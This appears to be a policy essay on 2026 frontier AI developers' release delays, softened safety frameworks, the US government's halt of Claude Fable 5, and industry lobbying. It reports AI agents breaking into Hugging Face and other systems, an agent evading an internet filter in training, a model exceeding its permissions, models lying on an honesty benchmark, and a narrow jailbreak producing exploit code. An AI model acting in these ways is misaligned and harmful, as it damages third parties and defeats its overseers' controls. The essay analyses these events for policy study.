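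The argument is therefore fairly strong for a determined group planning a biological attack, weak for impulsive misuse, and weaker still for accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad health advice, for instance, probably grows with the number of people who use a model. They add that someone could combine two models with slightly different abilities to do more damage than either would allow alone.

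Rivals' conduct matters even less when the danger is that a company's own model breaks out of its test environment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists separate cases in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic could have prevented the break-ins by its own models regardless of what Google did.

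A careful company that pauses development may also lose its place to a careless one. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues, for example, that Anthropic would be unwise to pause alone if advanced AI had an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when Anthropic built it quickly, but only 60 per cent when someone else did.

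That conclusion applies to stopping for good. Suppose a shorter pause raises Anthropic's own chance from 80 to 85 per cent but might let a rival get there first. With these figures, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of losing first place because of it is below 20 per cent. A company several months ahead could probably pause for six weeks and stay below that limit, while one with a lead of a few weeks could not. The calculation also relies on the company's opinion that it is safer than its competitors, and if every developer believes that about itself, none of them pauses.

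One company's restraint may also influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI made the same promise soon afterwards. That fits the laboratory race described earlier, in which players tended to respond to their opponent's last move.

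Giving evaluators access sets a developer back far less than pausing does. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its November delay. So at least one rival was still advancing quickly.

### Releases under disputed readings

A developer can also leave its rules unchanged and interpret them in its own favour. Gallagher gives examples from OpenAI, xAI and Google. She writes as a critic, but she includes the companies' replies.

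OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. In Gallagher's reading of the Preparedness Framework, that level also required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the disagreement before the release.

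In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act as agents. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time. On a test of a thousand questions, random error alone is about three percentage points either way, so this score is only weak evidence that the model's true rate is below the limit.

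Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially increased a model's performance. In February 2026, an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google first said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model. She does not prove this, but Google would have answered much of the criticism by publishing the additional evaluations at launch.

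### The delays OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's pauses followed serious incidents. In July 2026 its agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the two-week pause affected training aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

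OpenAI imposed a broader pause in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

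On 28 September, news outlets reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. This is the clearest case here of a developer accepting a test result that held up a release.

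OpenAI has not published an estimate of the cost. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release earlier that month, so it lost mainly the extra business the newer model would have attracted.

Outsiders also had little way to check the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed it in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold a model that had failed to meet its safety threshold, and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but that does not confirm when OpenAI stopped and restarted its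 training.

### The delays Anthropic accepted

Anthropic's longest delay was for Mythos. Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted by Tech Trenches. He gave no dollar figure. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $626 million a week in the first half of 2026. With the 43 per cent margin and the 20 per cent share of revenue used earlier, four months would come to roughly $900 million in lost profit. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

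In the summer, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents disclosed in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's pause had a similar trigger and length.

The measures Amodei announced on 30 November are harder to classify, and some news reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats a hold on releases and a delay in training as one decision, but the passages he quotes and the other coverage show they were separate.

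Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches, though Amodei did not name the models or say when it would end. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. These delays resulted from the company's judgement of its own safeguards, so they are a closer example of safety evaluations affecting a release than the more widely reported delay.

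That delay concerned pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic postponed the start for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. According to the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

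Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in training a new base model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the delay was meant to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. The November essay gave alignment as a second reason. Tech Trenches assumes that both documents describe the same delay, which seems likely, but the prospectus gave no start date to confirm it.

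Any lost sales will come later, if the finished model arrives late. Anthropic can recover part of the time because it continued smaller-scale research, as UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior people. These people would presumably have made its models more capable, so moving them may set the company back more than the six-week pause. Meanwhile, the company continued to release products, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

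Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the model for work on alignment and security. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. In the same essay, he recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry, at least about four times as long as Anthropic's own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

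Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed the training delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider had seen the original November date, but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

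The 14-day wait is easier to evade because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators inside the company who might be able to check those decisions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that these evaluators have less access in practice than employees do.

### What separates the two kinds of response

Recent public incidents could explain most of the cases. OpenAI's pauses, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's summer pause each came within about three months of the disclosure that the developer's own models had broken into other organisations' systems. No comparable incident preceded the framework changes of 2024 and 2025. The cost condition would predict this pattern, since a company under scrutiny has more trust to lose and faces a greater risk of liability if something goes wrong again.

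Mythos is an exception, because Anthropic began withholding it months before those incidents. The November delay is a partial exception. Amodei denied that any incident or suspected incident had caused it, but the October prospectus had just revealed that four models had reached outside systems during tests.

A lead over rivals explains less about why developers wait. Anthropic had a lead when it held Mythos back and, in thezvi's view, again in the autumn. But by Amodei's account it was also months ahead in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI had probably just lost first place when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, within a week of the release of Opus 5.5. A lead makes waiting easier, but these cases suggest that a company without one will sometimes wait too.

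The share listing may have affected how Anthropic presented its delay more than whether it delayed. OpenAI, which was not listed, also accepted delays. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk before the listing and to the public as responsible leadership afterwards, but admits that it cannot prove the timing was deliberate. The share price rose on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence of a motive, partly because MSCI added the shares to its indexes that day and index funds had to buy them.

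The framework changes and the delays differ more clearly in who controlled the decision. The framework changes removed or loosened obligations that could have forced a company to act, while in the delays the company chose when to start, how long to wait and what would be good enough to resume. Anthropic did both in February 2026, when it gave up the duty to pause and voluntarily held Mythos back. This suggests that developers may object less to waiting than to being required to wait, although thezvi took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down voluntarily either.

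These cases can't establish which explanation is right. They come mostly from two companies, and both appear in each group. The framework changes all date from February 2026 or earlier, while almost all the delays came after July. Anything else that changed in between, such as the models' abilities, the companies' revenue or the political mood, would fit the pattern equally well.

The public record is also selective, because companies announce the delays they accept, but staff can quietly interpret a borderline result in the company's favour without leaving a public trace. The best test would be a case in which a developer with no recent incident and no lead over competitors accepted an expensive delay because a threshold written in advance required it, but none of these cases fits that description.

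## What happened when the US government halted Claude Fable 5?

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays in 2026 were voluntary. But in June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and it did not publish any standard that the models had failed.

### Release and shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for everyone else. It routes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

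Misuse classifiers detect these requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. As a result, a jailbreak that barely gets past them usually reaches something harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

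The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. An executive order ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but the bureau relied on its export-control powers.

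Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since a customer's location or payment card doesn't establish citizenship. Anthropic would presumably also have had to check the users of other companies' products built on Fable 5. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models running.

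### Anthropic's four objections

Anthropic published its objections on the day it received the directive.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter's text does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check the complaint.

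Anthropic had, however, already reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was behind the directive. It later said that the report came from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. The government had not given Anthropic a written finding that explained which of these results justified a shutdown, so the company had to guess what it needed to disprove.

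Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The reported jailbreak was narrow and consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. On 12 June the company described the results as a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. This makes the finding somewhat more serious, because such code is closer to an attack than a list of flaws is.

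CAISI, the government's testing centre, provided the closest thing to an official check. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that another part of the Commerce Department had considered inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account, and a general verdict on the safeguards doesn't show how far someone could have extended this particular technique. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

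Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report. It also reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep attackers from obtaining these vulnerabilities or the exploit code.

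This is the best supported of the four objections, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it by running the same prompts on the other models. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, but no independent laboratory appears to have published a replication. The comparison also covers only what the researchers demonstrated. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with filters. A bypass that produced ordinary results on easy targets might have produced better ones on hard targets. The government may have been worried about this, though it doesn't seem to have said so publicly.

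Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because all of their safeguards have such weaknesses. Two weeks later, OpenAI was similarly cautious about its own safeguards, writing in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that no single safeguard is sufficient against determined misuse.

The argument is sound if the government was applying that standard, but Anthropic had inferred it from a single case. Officials might have had a narrower rule in mind, such as requiring developers to fix any known bypass in a model with exceptional hacking ability. Later events fit a narrower rule better. The government let Fable 5 return with a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, so it did not demand perfection, and other developers continued to release models. But the government never said what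 standard it had applied, so nobody could test Anthropic's prediction directly.

### The security experts' letter

On 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, asking the government to lift the directive. SC Media reported more than 100 signatories, and by 16 June there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

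The signatories supported two of Anthropic's objections. They wrote that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models could do similar work. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research.

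Professional network defenders are well placed to judge whether finding flaws in code counts as an attack. But many of them presumably use such models, so they also had an interest in getting this one back. Their letter came more than two weeks before Anthropic's 30 June account mentioned the exploit code, which some of them may not have known about. Their view that these models are not uniquely good is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5. The letter is therefore good evidence that experts found the order disproportionate, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have done.

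### The terms of return

The government restored access in stages, first approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed in a post on X. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

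Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, so by its own account it made the product less useful to prevent something that was not dangerous.

Anthropic also made four commitments:

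- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
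- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of these terms continued earlier cooperation. They come from Anthropic's account, so outsiders can't tell which ones the government demanded and which the company offered.

Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, which left governments without a standard for when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily others can find the technique.

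A published scale of this kind would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June. It would also have favoured Anthropic, whose third objection was that weaker models could do the same thing, because the first criterion gives a low score in that case. Like the clauses about competitors in developers' safety frameworks, this criterion becomes more lenient as other companies' models improve. There are good reasons to measure added risk this way, but the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would apply to.

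### Why fixing the model made more sense than fighting the order

Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed it publicly. Making a public statement and talking to officials cost little. A lawsuit would have cost much more, which may explain why it was unattractive.

Losing the new models for 19 days would cost Anthropic about $146 million in profit, on the assumptions used earlier for the Mythos delay. If a lawsuit cost $20 million in fees and $100 million in lost trust, it would need an 82 per cent chance of success to be worth filing, even if a court lifted the order on the first day. If the ruling took more than about three days, the lawsuit would cost more than it could save. These figures are rough. They assume the new models account for a fifth of revenue, which may be too high for models that had been on sale for only three days.

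In June, however, Anthropic did not know how long the order would last. If it had expected a six-month wait, the loss would have been about $1.4 billion and the break-even chance only about 9 per cent. The prospect of a quick settlement therefore removed much of the reason to sue, even for a company convinced that the finding was wrong. A settlement could also restore access without anyone deciding whether the finding was right. The government accepted the new filter, but that doesn't show whether the original safeguards were inadequate or the order was a false alarm.

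If a jailbreak really gave the public an exceptional hacking tool, the government would have reason to act quickly and keep the details secret, because a long hearing would leave the tool available and publishing the method would teach it to attackers. This justifies suspending a model before all the evidence is in. It is a weaker reason for not telling the developer in writing what the concern is, or for withholding a public explanation after the developer has blocked the technique.

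Anthropic objected to the evidence and procedure behind the order, not to the government having the power to block a release. It said that the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet those principles. A company gives up little by supporting a law that does not yet exist, but Anthropic also disabled the models on the day it received an order it considered mistaken.

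### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026). Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that only a small group of partners would get GPT-5.6 at first. He discussed the model with Lutnick the same day, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

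The preview began on 26 June. Quartz reported that there were 20 partners and quoted a memo in which Altman said that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said it was starting with the preview at the government's request. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks.

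OpenAI's own threshold did not require the restriction. The company reported that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. But OpenAI gave its own safety reason for releasing the model in phases, saying that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The public record therefore doesn't show how much of the delay was due to the government.

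Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. The order may well have made a refusal look riskier, but this timing suggests that it wasn't the only reason OpenAI agreed.

The restrictions ended after about two weeks, and OpenAI set the general release for Thursday 9 July. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official then denied that the government had cleared the model, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide on timing and scope.

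That is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval. Both statements could be narrowly accurate if the government approved the early users but left the general release to OpenAI. Either way, a request is harder to contest than an order, because officials can say that they have decided nothing. Anthropic could at least dispute the scope of its directive and the evidence for it.

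### The lawsuit over the framework's text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the unpublished federal framework, the terms of participation, the participants and the legal basis. It sued on 1 September. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of September. The memorandum also cites a case that Legion LegalTech brought against the United States on 23 June, apparently over the Anthropic directive.

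Protect Democracy argued that secret rules make ordinary accountability impossible. Companies can't know what the government expects of them, Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and courts can't review a decision they can't identify. Because developers release new models every few weeks or months, the government might review several more under the same unpublished rules before an ordinary lawsuit ended. The group contrasted this secrecy with the response to the attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports within about six weeks.

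The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld records about the framework in October despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny, the government cites a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal basis and withheld the draft on grounds that include attorney-client privilege.

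Bot Mutiny reports that 28 of the 30 withheld records on the government's list are messages to AI companies, naming trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a model. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September. The first date is the day before OpenAI's preview began and the government approved Mythos 5 for some organisations. The records support Altman's account that officials were approving individual customers, although the list doesn't show which companies or models the messages concerned.

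Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withholding by 6 November. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the classified benchmarks and thresholds would stay secret, because the group did not ask for them. Developers and the public could read the procedure but still wouldn't know what test result makes a model subject to it.

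## What do developers ask lawmakers for?

Developers lobby for both looser and stricter rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked for both. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers often moved toward what companies wanted but rarely gave them all of it. It is often unclear whether the companies' requests caused the changes.

### California, New York and the EU

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

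In July 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove the penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm, and to remove the new state agency that would have overseen developers. It argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. In August a State Assembly committee made both changes, and also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The state could still ask a court to stop an imminent danger, but a careless developer would no longer risk a fine for carelessness alone and would pay damages only if something went wrong.

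Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour, including some from companies that opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their cost and size rather than how people would use them, and said smaller models could be just as dangerous. Opponents had made similar arguments, but that doesn't show they persuaded him.

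The laws that followed were milder. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, and he describes all three as transparency legislation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that create an unreasonable risk. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. It also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, rather than those that spent more than $100 million on training. Of these changes, dropping the ban matters most for release delays, because even the original fines were small compared with what a large developer earns in a day. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the changes with the bill's sponsors in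 private, so it is hard to tell how much companies influenced the new text. Investors and trade groups had opposed the original, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

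A week before the code appeared, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act, covering both high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models. They got part of what they asked for in 2026, when a law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones that could affect a frontier release.

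### The shorter federal review

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 was weakened twice before President Trump signed it. An early version would have required companies to share advanced models with the government before launch, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*. By May, the draft made sharing voluntary and gave agencies up to 90 days of access before public release. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that some companies wanted 14 days instead, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

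The cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the 30 days as access before the public gets the model, but Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) notes that under the order they end with the release to "trusted partners". If those partners then used a model for a month before everyone else, the government would first see it about 60 days before the public launch, a cut of 30 days rather than 60.

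Even so, shortening the review by 60 days could save Anthropic about $460 million in profit per release, based on its average revenue in the first half of 2026 and the margin and share of revenue used earlier. This assumes that the company would otherwise have launched on the first day of the review. In practice, the review would overlap with other preparations, so the saving would usually be smaller.

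Trump had planned to sign the earlier draft on 21 May. The White House had sent invitations, and some executives were travelling to Washington when he called off the ceremony. He told reporters that he didn't like parts of the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

The best-documented intervention came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, rather than from a developer. According to The Decoder, officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and believed he could accept it, but he phoned Trump that morning without telling them.

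The developers' own role is disputed. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* cites a Washington Post report, based on three unnamed people, that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also contacted the president before the ceremony. Musk called this false and wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the president dropped the order.

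One of the Post's sources gave a sequence of events that might explain part of the disagreement. As enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays it, Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. Later that afternoon he spoke to executives including Musk and Zuckerberg, then told his staff that the order could not go ahead. Both men could therefore have called after the postponement but before Trump dropped the order. This account comes from a single anonymous source, and it contradicts Meta's statement if the order was still under consideration when Zuckerberg called.

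Some companies asked for a shorter window, and the window became shorter, but no published document links the request to the change. Other people were also shaping the text. For instance, the signed order, unlike the draft, makes the Commerce Department work through its standards institute, NIST, and nobody has reported that industry asked for this.

According to Mint, Sacks objected to the draft because companies would feel compelled to seek clearance whatever the order said, reviews might slow down even small updates, and a later administration could abuse the system. Officials replied that the order would not cover minor updates and would not bind a future president. But a future president could also write a stricter order, even without this one as a precedent.

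His first argument looks stronger after June. Within weeks of signing an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the administration had shut down two Anthropic models and, by Sam Altman's account, was approving OpenAI's early customers one by one. But it imposed export controls on Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI, and it could have done both without the order. A longer voluntary review might even have found the problem with Fable 5 before the launch.

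Developers have been more directly involved in other federal texts. Zuckerberg proposed the September 2026 White House accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it, according to reports in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign. The administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier developers, but the order stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

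### Lobbying, elections and state laws

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and that Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 on issues ranging from children's safety to taxes, so its total is a poor measure of its lobbying on AI.

Far more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In November 2025 it named Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First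 Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

These sums date from before the main part of the 2026 campaign, so they don't show either side's total spending. They are small compared with the cost of a delay. Anthropic's $20 million is less than it would lose from a three-day delay, under the same assumptions as before. Leading the Future's $125 million is less than the $200 million campaign in the earlier example, which was worth running even with a low chance of success.

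Much of this money supports a national law that would override state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules. The House of Representatives then passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban. Anthropic had opposed it.

Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws, though the ones in California and New York are now very similar. A bill that only removed state laws would weaken safety regulation, but one that also set stronger federal rules might strengthen it. Senate negotiators were working on a bill with federal rules in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block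 unsafe models.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for binding national requirements for the most capable models. It wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, tougher cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates". A model must normally pass a gate before it goes further, but the press accounts don't explain who would decide whether it had passed.

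This was a clear change of position for OpenAI, which now said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that it would support state legislation until Congress acted. It also endorsed four California bills. NDTV reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them, while OpenAI says that it had not endorsed some of them in the past. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill for mandatory federal reviews a year before this change.

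OpenAI's support for two of the four bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, came too late to affect whether they became law. Newsom signed both on the day OpenAI announced its support, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. These two are more relevant here because they create a framework for outside evaluation and audits. The others deal with AI-enabled biological threats and with chatbots for children.

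OpenAI's change came two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. After such an attack, lawmakers are more likely to act regardless of what the company wants, so it may prefer to help write the rules. OpenAI may also have changed its mind about the danger. The timing fits either explanation.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's essay

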